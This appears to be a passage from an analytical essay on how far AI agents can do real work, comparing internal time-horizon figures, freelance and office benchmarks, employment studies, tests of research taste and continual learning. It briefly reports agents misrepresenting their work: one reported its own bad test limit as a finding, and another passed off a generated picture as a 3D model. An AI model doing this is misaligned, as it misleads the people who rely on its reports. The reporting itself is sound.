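Naam compares these figures with what benchmarks would predict. METR has not tested every model, so he estimates horizons from Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which about five points have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. His estimates for OpenAI and Google are about nine hours and six hours, respectively, which are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

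Those predictions are reasonable. Earlier models' 80% horizons were five to ten times shorter than their 50% horizons. If the same is true of GPT-6 Astra and its 50% horizon is 40 hours, its 80% horizon would be four to eight hours. Naam may have overestimated a little, but not by enough to explain a 33-fold gap.

Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for failures the agents didn't cause, since researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and the tools agents use can break. The gap of 33 times remains after this adjustment. He describes only OpenAI's figure as adjusted, which may partly explain why Google's is lower.

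Experts' speed probably explains much of the gap. METR's testers are new to each project, whereas a company's researchers have usually worked on the same code for months. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer on some of METR's own programming work than the people who maintained the code. If OpenAI estimates task lengths by the speed of its own staff, a two-hour task there might take one of METR's testers 10 to 36 hours. Dividing Naam's gap by 5 to 18 leaves a factor of about 2 to 7 for OpenAI and about 2 to 8 for Google.

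Incomplete instructions could account for some of the rest. METR writes out everything a newcomer needs, but a colleague might ask for "the same chart as last time" and expect the agent to know which one. Naam's adjustment removes some truly ambiguous tasks, but probably not those that any experienced employee would have understood.

Companies also judge success differently. METR uses a program to check whether the result passes, while a researcher may reject code that works but is badly organised. METR found that its own results dropped substantially when it graded agents' work as a whole instead of by program. OpenAI's figures for November count only tasks that agents finished alone, although people often step in on the longer ones, as Help Net Security noted. If a researcher corrects an agent early to save time, a task the agent would probably have finished alone may be counted as a failure.

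The choice of tasks also affects the results, though it is hard to predict in which direction. People who know that agents are good at short, routine tasks may bundle them into larger requests or automate them completely, leaving harder tasks in the data. But people may also avoid giving agents work that seems hopeless, which would make the agents look better than they are.

### Whether the gap is widening

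A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. If real work follows the same trend as the benchmark, doubling every 3.6 months, the company figures are about a year and a half behind the benchmark. Forecasts from METR's chart would then be about a year and a half too early, which matters a good deal for a prediction of AGI in 2027 but very little for one in the 2030s.

More importantly, Naam claims that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success lengthened much more slowly from June to October than either the METR trend or the original *AI 2027* scenario predicts.

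OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. Taking each band at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and fitting METR's curve to the two rates for each month gives:

| Horizon implied by OpenAI's rates | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 80% success | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6 times in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months but still very fast. The 80% horizon hardly moved, which agrees with Naam. Agents became much better at long tasks but not much more reliable at short ones.

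The 80% row is less reliable than the 50% row. Every success rate used to calculate it is below 50%, so the calculation extends the curve well beyond the data, as it did for the 99% horizon. The October figure matches Naam's 16 minutes, but he had more data and made his own adjustments, so the match may be partly luck.

The pace at 80% still makes an enormous difference to any forecast. An agent that starts at 16 minutes needs just over seven doublings to reach a 40-hour week:

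| Doubling time at 80% success | Time to reach a working week |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months | About 2 years |
| 5 months | About 3 years |
| 18 months | About 11 years |

If researchers have been giving agents harder tasks as the agents improved, OpenAI's figures understate progress, and the shorter times are more likely. A company could check this by giving each new model the same set of real tasks from its own staff.

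## How much paid work AI agents can do

OpenAI and Google measured their agents mainly on the work of AI researchers, much of which is programming. Most people who work at a computer do something else, such as designing kitchens, editing videos or preparing accounts. Several groups have built tests from this wider range of work, and the same model can get very different results on them. In 2026, GPT-5.5 did at least as well as professionals on 85% of the tasks in one test but only 6% of the projects in another.

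### The Remote Labor Index

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index, the test with the low score (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 358 freelancers from the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their finished projects. After several rounds of checks, the final set had 240 projects, including some from outside Upwork. Together these represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth $143,991. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few cost more than $10,000.

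Each project consists of a brief, the input files and a professional's finished work. An agent gets the brief and the files. Three evaluators compare its result with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the work they had ordered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's.

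The percentages below correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240.

| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch, October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | 15.8% | 38 |

Fable 5's score was initially 16.1% because evaluators had judged only 218 of the projects by then, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Fable 5 still leads Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, but the ranking doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or the later Fable models, so the best current agents would probably score higher.

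Agents also work under better conditions than they did at launch. In 2025 they had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised each result until it accepted the result or the budget ran out, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Longer time limits and more software were already in place when Opus 4.5 scored 3.75%, so they can't explain most of the rise. However, Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, three times that of the other two models tested in July.

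If the odds of success rose as much in the eight months after July as in the eight months before, the best agent would complete about 58% of the projects by early 2027. This is only an illustration, because the remaining projects may be harder and testers can't keep improving the conditions at the same rate.

### What agents get right and wrong

In the first round, agents did best at audio work, such as separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and at making logos and advertisements. They also wrote some good reports and produced interactive charts from data. Most of the failures were obvious. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the results, missing or unfinished parts in 36%, corrupted files in 18% and inconsistencies in 15%, and some results had more than one of these problems. One agent delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes. In another project, a house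 looked different from one picture to the next.

The newer failures are harder to spot. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was untextured and badly formed.

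This makes the test hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about earlier models. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, more than double the true rates. To catch the fake bathroom, a judge must open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it, and agents are weak at that kind of work. A firm that uses one agent to check another may have the same problem.

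METR's method of measuring time horizons does not work on these projects either. It relies on tasks that take people longer being harder for AI, but on the Remote Labor Index an agent's success rate is flat or rises slightly with the length of the project. An agent may fail to transcribe a piece of music that a professional could transcribe quickly, yet it can finish hours' worth of coding in minutes. A time horizon measured on software is therefore weak evidence of how much other remote work an agent can do.

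### Whether the agents would save a client money

A client could try Fable 5 first on every project and hire a freelancer when it fails. With a success rate of 15.8%, this saves money only if attempts are cheap. If each attempt used the full $150, the client would spend about $950 for each acceptable result from the agent. Trying the agent first would then save money only on projects that cost more than about $950 to hire out, and the average project costs about $600. The client would also have to spend time judging each attempt.

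If the price of an attempt fell to $30 and the success rate stayed the same, the threshold would be $190, slightly below the price of the median project. Trying an agent also makes more sense if the client can predict which projects will succeed. For example, an agent is probably already worth trying for removing background noise from a recording, even though it would fail at most of the other projects in the index.

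Mazeika and colleagues measure the savings with "autoflation", the fall in the total cost of all 240 projects if the client uses the cheapest acceptable method for each. This leaves out the cost of failed attempts, so it gives the savings for a client who already knows which projects agents can complete. In the first round Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these made up only 1.2% of the total value, so it succeeded mostly on cheap ones.

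### Tests with higher scores

OpenAI's GDPval tests AI models on 1,320 tasks that experts wrote for 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. In one task, a supervisor at a private investigation firm turns two field reports into a single report on an insurance claim. The tasks take professionals about seven hours on average. Other experts compare the AI's result with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie. The best model won or tied on 74% of tasks in February 2026, and GPT-5.5 did so on 84.9% in April, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

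OpenAI has since built a second version of the test from longer projects in areas such as consulting, finance and design. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on this version. The test is internal, so outsiders can't check how demanding it is.

*APEX-Agents* (2026) covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Professionals acted out projects to create 33 simulated workplaces, with the files and programs a team would use, then wrote 480 tasks set in them. The best model scored 24% at launch in January 2026, and Opus 4.6 scored 30% a month later.

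*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test of about 1,500 tasks in 55 fields, based largely on projects that had taken experts days or weeks. In June, the agents tested fully passed less than 1% of the hardest tasks on average. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model a score of 59.3% on the test, including credit for partly finished work. The model fully passed 34.2% of the tasks, according to the *Agents' Last Exam* ranking published by the data company Snorkel AI.

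The testers later revised the benchmark. Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra as passing 42.6% of tasks in full on version 1.1, so the change of version alone added eight points. In a later Snorkel AI ranking, GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 47.5%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9% and Qwen 4 at 46.7%. The test has 122 tasks, so GPT-6.2 Astra passed only one more than Qwen 4. The ranking leaves out nine of Fable 5.2's tasks because a fallback model had handled them, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). With those nine included, its score could be anywhere from 43% to 51%.

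AutomationBench comes from Zapier, whose software passes work between business applications. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on it and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%.

### Full completion and partial credit

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) shows how much an agent's results can depend on how its work is marked. It tests agents on 108 computer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. To claim expenses, for example, an agent has to follow a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and a bank account, and notice a new message that changes the task halfway through. It also has to ask the user about a discrepancy it can't resolve from the files.

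Each task has an average of 27 checkpoints, which determine its partial score. Opus 4.8 had the best result at launch, with a partial score of 54.8%, but it fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks. It therefore earned about 43% of the credit, on average, on the tasks it failed. That work may be useful to a person who can finish it, but its usefulness isn't always proportional to its score, for example when a claim form has the wrong amount.

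Ranking agents by partial credit can also put them in the wrong order. Sai, an agent from the company Simular, has a partial score of 73.0% but completes only 28.25% of the tasks, according to Steel, which compiles benchmark results. Claude Opus 5 has a lower partial score of 70.2% but completes 44.3%, according to OpenAI and Snorkel AI. The two agents' figures come from slightly different sets of tasks, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. GPT-6 Astra's much-quoted 72.6% is also a partial score.

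The agents were good at clicking, typing and coding. They failed because they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the work, guessed when they should have asked, and did not check the result. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes. Since catching errors can help a long task as much as avoiding them, this may be one of the easier weaknesses to fix.

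### Why one model gets such different scores

The clearest comparison uses a single model, so the table shows results published between April and July 2026 for GPT-5.5 on four of the tests.

| Test | What the agent produces | How testers judge it | GPT-5.5's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Mostly documents and spreadsheets | Experts compare it with a professional's work | 84.9% as good or better |
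| Agents' Last Exam, easiest tasks | Files from professional software | Automatic checks against an expert's result | Under 50% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | A finished piece of computer work | Nearly all automatic checks | About 13% complete |
| Agents' Last Exam, hardest tasks | Files from professional software | Automatic checks against an expert's result | Under 10% |
| Remote Labor Index | Often video, 3D models, images or sound | Evaluators decide if a client would accept it | 6.3% |

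The most surprising gap in agents' results is between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, because judges answer nearly the same question in both and the agent gets all the information it needs. Projects in the Remote Labor Index take people 29 hours on average, about four times as long as GDPval tasks. But agents do no worse on the Index's long projects than on its short ones, so length is probably not the main reason for the gap.

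The type of output better explains the difference. More than half of GDPval's tasks involve research, and the results are mostly text or office files, which language models handle well. The Remote Labor Index leans towards visual and audio work, and the projects that AI agents completed successfully in 2025 included those most like GDPval's tasks, such as report writing. One model wrote a better insurance report than a professional did, but it could not reliably tell whether its own animation looked right.

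The two tests may also hold AI to different standards, because the index compares it with work that freelancers mostly did for paying clients, while GDPval compares it with work that experts produced for the test. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that little is known about how judges in either test avoided being swayed by superficial qualities. A polished report with a mistake several pages in might win a quick comparison and still cause trouble for whoever relies on it.

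APEX-Agents makes agents find relevant information among irrelevant files, and OSWorld 2.0 hides information or changes it during the task. This makes both tests harder than GDPval, even though their tasks are shorter. APEX-Agents also revised its tasks to be harder for models, so its low scores may understate how well agents would do a banker's ordinary work.

Agents' Last Exam may err in the opposite direction. Sun and colleagues accept only tasks whose results a program can check, so they would reject a request to design a game with monsters but accept one to reproduce an existing game exactly. This rule makes marking cheap and consistent, but it excludes the work that depends most on taste. It also makes the test resemble the exercises companies use to train models, which could help explain why its scores have risen so quickly.

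### Why a high score would not automate a job

Brand and Burnham reviewed GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index in February 2026 and concluded that even near-perfect scores would not mean AI could do whole jobs. In all three tests, the agent gets one fixed request, works alone and hands in one result. Employees usually have to find out what the client wants, ask questions, show a draft and revise it. They also have to know their company's policies and plans, and keep several pieces of work going at once.

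The tasks are also clearer than most requests people get at work. Experts rated 89% of GDPval's public tasks as well specified, according to *DAYJOB* (2026), a newer benchmark for health care and finance. The Remote Labor Index left out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, such as tutoring and project management. An agent could therefore complete all 240 of its projects and still be unable to do a large part of remote work.

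Brand and Burnham expect agents that score highly on these tests to change jobs the way coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. This seems right for agents that can do only what the tests measure, but an agent that also learned a firm's habits and asked good questions would need less delegation. The three tests would not show whether an agent could do this.

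Epoch AI tried to test agents on something closer to a real job by giving them its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average but failed every task. When Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 designed a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style to follow.

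These results are more encouraging for AI than they first appear. Hong and colleagues removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. So AI failed every remaining task partly because of how they chose the tasks. The chart task also suggests how AI may spread through an office. A tool that meets 65% of a task's requirements changes little, since somebody has to find and fix the rest, but once it reliably meets them all, the firm can hand over the task immediately.

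### Agents that run a business

Running a shop tests some of what these benchmarks leave out, because nobody specifies the work in advance, customers respond to what the agent does, and profit takes weeks to appear.

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system, while people did the physical work. Anthropic reported that the shop lost money. Claude was good at finding suppliers, but it sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them and let customers talk it into discounts. It also failed to take up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost about $15, saying only that it would keep the request in mind.

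These were mistakes of business judgement, and testing the agent on separate tasks would probably not have revealed them. It is easy to test whether an agent can write to a supplier, but harder to test whether it recognises a good deal that nobody has told it to look for. The trial used a model that is now old, and the customers were Anthropic employees who enjoyed trying to trick it.

A larger San Francisco shop run by an AI agent reportedly lost $62,000 in four months. The loss alone does not show how well the agent managed the shop, because new shops often lose money at first, and San Francisco rent and wages could account for much of the loss under any manager. A fair test would compare several shops with similar premises and budgets, some run by agents and some by people. A single shop mainly provides a record of decisions that an experienced shopkeeper can review.

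### Physical work

Freelance projects and office tasks leave out physical work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, and that the tasks they can do take up 34% of all working hours. If robots can also do three-quarters of physical work when it is measured by time, physical tasks make up about 45% of paid work in the United States.

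Under OpenAI's Charter, AGI must outperform people at "most economically valuable work". If that means more than half of all working hours, a system that did no physical work would have to outperform people at about 91% of the rest. The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index is far below that.

The three-quarters figure is much less dramatic than it sounds, because most of these robots work only in limited settings. Driving and warehouse work are the most exposed to automation. Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in some cities, and warehouse robots move goods around buildings laid out to suit them, with flat floors and labelled shelves. Robots can do little of a nurse's or a general repairer's work even under highly controlled conditions. A repairer, for example, may face a different problem on each job.

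Cost is another obstacle for robots. Anthropic finds that they can compete with human wages on only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Each year, robots have also become able to do about 2% of the physical work they could not do before. At that pace, it would take about 34 years to halve the quarter of physical work they still cannot do.

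These projections are a reasonable guide if the pace of robotics does not change much, but they are not evidence about whether it will. People who expect AI to automate research within a few years would reject them, since better AI could improve robot control and help design cheaper robots. That is possible, but factories would still have to build the robots, and even a capable robot has to cost less than the person it replaces.

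### Use of AI and its effect on employment

If agents could already do a large share of paid work cheaply, firms would presumably be using them for it, and some are. OpenAI said in April 2026 that more than 85% of its staff used its coding tool Codex every week, including people in finance and marketing. Its finance team used Codex to review 24,771 tax forms and finished two weeks earlier than the year before. Other firms are unlikely to match this, because OpenAI sells the tool and knows it better than any customer. Codex also helped the finance team work faster but did not replace it.

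Sun and colleagues argue that progress on benchmarks has had surprisingly little effect on the economy because the benchmarks don't measure valuable work. Epoch AI's findings suggest a simpler reason, that agents still leave too much for people to correct. Better benchmarks would help developers find those faults, but firms would still have to wait for someone to fix them.

Employment figures are the most direct evidence on whether AI is replacing workers, but they are hard to interpret. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. Such estimates depend on what researchers assume employment would otherwise have been.

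The answer depends heavily on that trend. Suppose a country had 60 million white-collar jobs six years ago. It would now have 65.6 million if they had grown by 1.5% a year, or 64.1 million if they had grown by 1.1%. An error of 0.4 percentage points in the assumed growth rate could therefore create or remove a gap of 1.5 million jobs.

Even a real gap could have causes other than AI. American interest rates began to rise in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and higher rates make firms more cautious about hiring. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and later cut back. Both would slow hiring in the same offices at about the same time as AI would.

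Comparing workers within the same firms can rule out some other explanations for a fall in employment. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University made this comparison in 2025 using records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks rather than to help them do the tasks themselves.

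This is better evidence than a national trend, because a firm that is short of money would normally cut back on more than its youngest programmers. It also fits what agents can do, since beginners tend to get short, well-specified tasks. But employers often stop hiring beginners first in any slowdown, and software firms had more excess hiring to correct than most. The method removes shocks that affect a whole firm equally, but one that mainly affects its junior programmers would still look like an effect of AI.

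In a 2025 study of Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI had almost no effect on pay or hours. They linked surveys of workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. The two findings may both be right, because an average across all workers can hide a fall among the youngest, and Danish employers may have responded differently from American ones. Both studies also cover the years when most people used AI as a chatbot, before agents could work alone for hours.

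Cohere Labs' *AI Future of Work Evidence Gap* argues that the debate about jobs relies on too little evidence and that policymakers need better data. Payroll records that also showed which firms had adopted agents, and for which tasks, would help most. Researchers could then compare similar firms before and after adoption. They would still have to account for why firms adopt when they do, since a company that already plans to shrink may buy agents for that reason.

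## Whether AI agents can judge and learn without clear feedback

The agent that ran a shop in Anthropic's office made bad business decisions, some of which would have taken weeks of sales to reveal. In much paid work, results likewise come slowly, have several possible causes, or are a matter of opinion. Sceptics such as Marcus expect AI to keep struggling with such work. People who expect AGI within a few years think either that better training will fix the problem or that automated AI researchers will.

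### Why AI improves fastest at work that is easy to check

Companies use reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason. A model attempts a problem many times, a program grades each attempt, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that all the major general-purpose models had been trained this way by late 2025, and that gains were striking in subjects where answers are easy to verify.

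The method needs many reliable verdicts. If a program takes a minute to test, one machine can run 1,440 tests a day. A shop that needs three months to find out whether it chose the right stock gets four verdicts a year, and any of them may be due to the weather. Lee points out in the newsletter Understanding AI that people in real workplaces may not even agree on whether somebody did a task well.

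METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found the pattern this would predict. Agents completed projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, as in rewriting existing software or finding security flaws. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do. But reinforcement learning may not be the whole explanation. Epoch AI notes that companies began using more of it at about the same time as they began giving models more computing power to think before answering.

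### METR's tests of judgement

METR's November 2026 update included two tests without an answer key. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America.

Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations in the first test useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if an evaluation can pass the bar without being good enough for a researcher to use. Models have clearly improved at designing evaluations, but METR's researchers would still have to design their own.

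METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks before the model's release in September. One was a cheaper version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Another used a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated. Speedrun results can be measured by time, but the only standard for the arguments task is other people's opinions. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

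### Choosing between research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models have research taste when judging ideas for AI safety work. They started with 93 proposals people had written for a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and used Claude Opus 4.6 to work out what question each proposal might answer. Claude then wrote new proposals for those questions and some others. For each question, four experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

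The researchers often disagreed, sometimes about whether a technique would work and sometimes because one of them had misread the text. Estimated agreement was 53% before the discussions, and 68% afterwards for the scores that researchers felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time.

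Claude Fable 5 scored highest, agreeing with the labels on 60% of pairs, or about 55 of them. Random guessing would do at least that well about once in 26 attempts. If twenty models all guessed, there would be a roughly even chance that at least one would score 55 or more, so even the best result is weak evidence of taste. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the strongest models at the time, scored near chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and two other new models scored near it.

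The 77% figure applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because people agreed about them, so researchers would do worse on ordinary pairs. The labels also record what researchers prefer, which may not be what would turn out best, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points for it. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* also doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion.

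Still, errors in AI verdicts would be a problem for a company that wanted to use them as training feedback. Suppose one judge is right 77% of the time and another 60%. If the errors were independent, a majority vote would need about seven verdicts from the first judge to be right 95% of the time, and about 65 from the second. Sixty-five copies of the same model would not be enough, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

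### Other tests of taste

Some researchers test AI judgment against later outcomes rather than opinions. An early attempt, *TastyBench*, tested whether models could predict which of two papers would gain citations faster. The models did badly, but the benchmark's creators suspect that citations are a poor measure of a paper's value.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models read the literature of four research fields up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals, then compared these with the papers people published in 2026. The models took up much the same tasks and methods as the human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. When experts rated proposals and papers without knowing which were which, the AI proposals did worst on expected success, and those with ideas that no human paper shared got the lowest ratings of all. Nobody has tried those ideas, so the experts may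 be wrong about some of them.

A model can also appear to have taste when it is only reacting to how a question is presented. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) found that AI judges' verdicts on scientific hypotheses changed significantly when the testers swapped the order or rephrased the question. The study used models from 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent.

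*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) asks each of its 502 two-choice questions in both orders and counts an answer as correct only if the model is right both times. A model that always picked the first option would score 50% under ordinary marking and 0% under this rule. A model that knew 40% of the answers and picked the first option for the rest would score 70% under ordinary marking, but this rule would give its true score of 40%.

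It may be possible to train taste by using hindsight. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026), models from three families look at evidence that appeared after two proposals were written, and the majority decides which proposal was better. The method then teaches a model to predict that verdict from the proposals alone. In its simplest form, it estimates each proposal's score on six criteria and calculates:

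P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆)))

Each x is A's score minus B's on one criterion, and each w is how much that criterion matters to researchers in general. If the two proposals score equally on everything, the probability is 50%. This turns years of slow feedback into a training signal, which is what people with short timelines hope for. But the panel consists of AI models, so it could pass on their shared blind spots. Hindsight also provides little evidence about proposals that nobody pursued.

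### Successes that needed long searches

AI systems that choose so poorly between research proposals have still had some remarkable research successes in 2026. The Riemann hypothesis proof is the hardest of these for sceptics to explain away. The proof checker Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it helps to complete the proof, so a search can go on for months without useful feedback even though the finished proof is easy to check. Alpöge supplied some of the judgement, but Claude found much of the proof itself, so it must have either had some sense of which steps were promising or been able to try enough of them not to need one.

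Automated alignment research is a clearer example of agents trying many ideas. In August 2026, AI agents working as researchers at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. The agents could try a method, measure the failure again and keep whatever helped. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* cautions that the evaluations are only proxies for real misbehaviour, and it did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training.

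Anthropic published these results in the same month as *TASTE*. The two are compatible, because an agent that can test ideas cheaply has less need to choose them well. The average cost of finding an idea that works is the cost of a trial divided by the fraction of ideas that work. Suppose 2% of an agent's ideas work and 10% of a good researcher's do. At $50 a trial, the agent spends $2,500 for each success and the researcher $500, and a company might pay the difference to have the agent work all night. At $1 million a trial, about what a large experiment might cost, the agent spends $50 million for each success and the researcher $10 million.

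A checkable goal therefore explains much of these successes, but its value depends on how much time and money each check takes. Poor judgement about what to try may hardly slow AI research that relies on small experiments, but it would be a serious handicap in choosing the design of the next large model, running a clinical trial or deciding which factory to build.

OpenAI's staff still seem to supply most of the main ideas, while agents did more of the building and testing between January and August, according to Help Net Security.

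### Where checking does not explain the results

Some of OpenAI's figures don't fit the idea that AI does well wherever success is easy to check. Its agents were much better at communication than at writing the code that runs finished models, even though the code is easier to check. Engineers can time it and compare its output with a known result, while the quality of a report's writing is a matter of opinion.

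The difficulty may come from OpenAI's private software. An engineer who has worked with it for a year knows which parts break, but an agent starts each task without that experience unless somebody has written it down. If this is the main cause, better feedback in training would help less than an ability to learn on the job.

### Learning on the job

Using a model usually doesn't change its weights (the internal values set during training), so an agent's experience is kept only in the record of its current work and in any notes it makes.

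Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, argued in a June 2025 essay that human-level AI will take longer to arrive than many expect, mainly because models don't learn on the job as people do. He compared instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending them away, and writing down what went wrong for the next student, who has never played either. He thought no written instructions would be good enough. Patel guessed that by about 2032 AI would learn office work on the job as easily as a person does.

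The obvious remedy is to keep training the model as it works, which researchers call continual learning. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting. The same weights store many facts and skills, so training on new material damages old knowledge unless the training method protects it. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues trained a model on new facts and retested it on general-knowledge questions. Ordinary training cut its score by 89%. When they added a special memory layer and updated only the small part of it that the new facts used most, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts about as well as with ordinary training.

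Another approach, tested by MIT researchers in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), is to have a model rewrite a passage as study material and then train on it. Afterwards the model correctly answered 47% of questions about the passage without seeing it, compared with 33.5% after training on the original text. It learned to write good study material through reinforcement learning, with its score on the questions as the reward. This method needs questions with known answers, which an agent learning a firm's habits would not have. The model also forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones.

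*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reported better results in teaching a model several skills in turn, with little loss of the earlier ones. The method gives a model an example of how to do a task, then trains the same model to behave that way without the example. A person still learns far more in a year at a job, and the researchers chose what the model should learn.

### Whether notes are enough

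Dario Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that continual learning might not be a barrier, because models already know so much from training and can take in so much at once. A record of a million tokens holds roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. An agent could therefore take in a new firm's manuals and much of its correspondence before starting work, which gives his view some support.

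Keeping a useful record for months is harder. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes a model that repeatedly rewrote its own notes. When the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens, its accuracy was 66.7%. At the next rewrite it condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored without notes. Adding and correcting separate entries instead of rewriting everything improved results on several tests. This suggests that some weaknesses of notes come from poor methods of keeping them, which engineers can fix.

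GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 support the same conclusion, since a better harness made up for its weak notes, but only over short games. Epoch AI's EBR-bench, on which models struggled in July, tests something closer to learning a job. Nobody has published an equally direct test of the newest models over weeks of work.

Whether an agent learns by keeping notes or by changing its weights, it also has to interpret its experience correctly. If a shop's sales fall after a price rise, the agent has to work out whether the price, the season or a new competitor was responsible before it can store a useful lesson. If it guesses wrong, it will repeat its mistake more confidently. Methods that protect old knowledge do not help with this, so an agent that could remember everything might still learn a job badly if its judgement were as poor as the TASTE results suggest.
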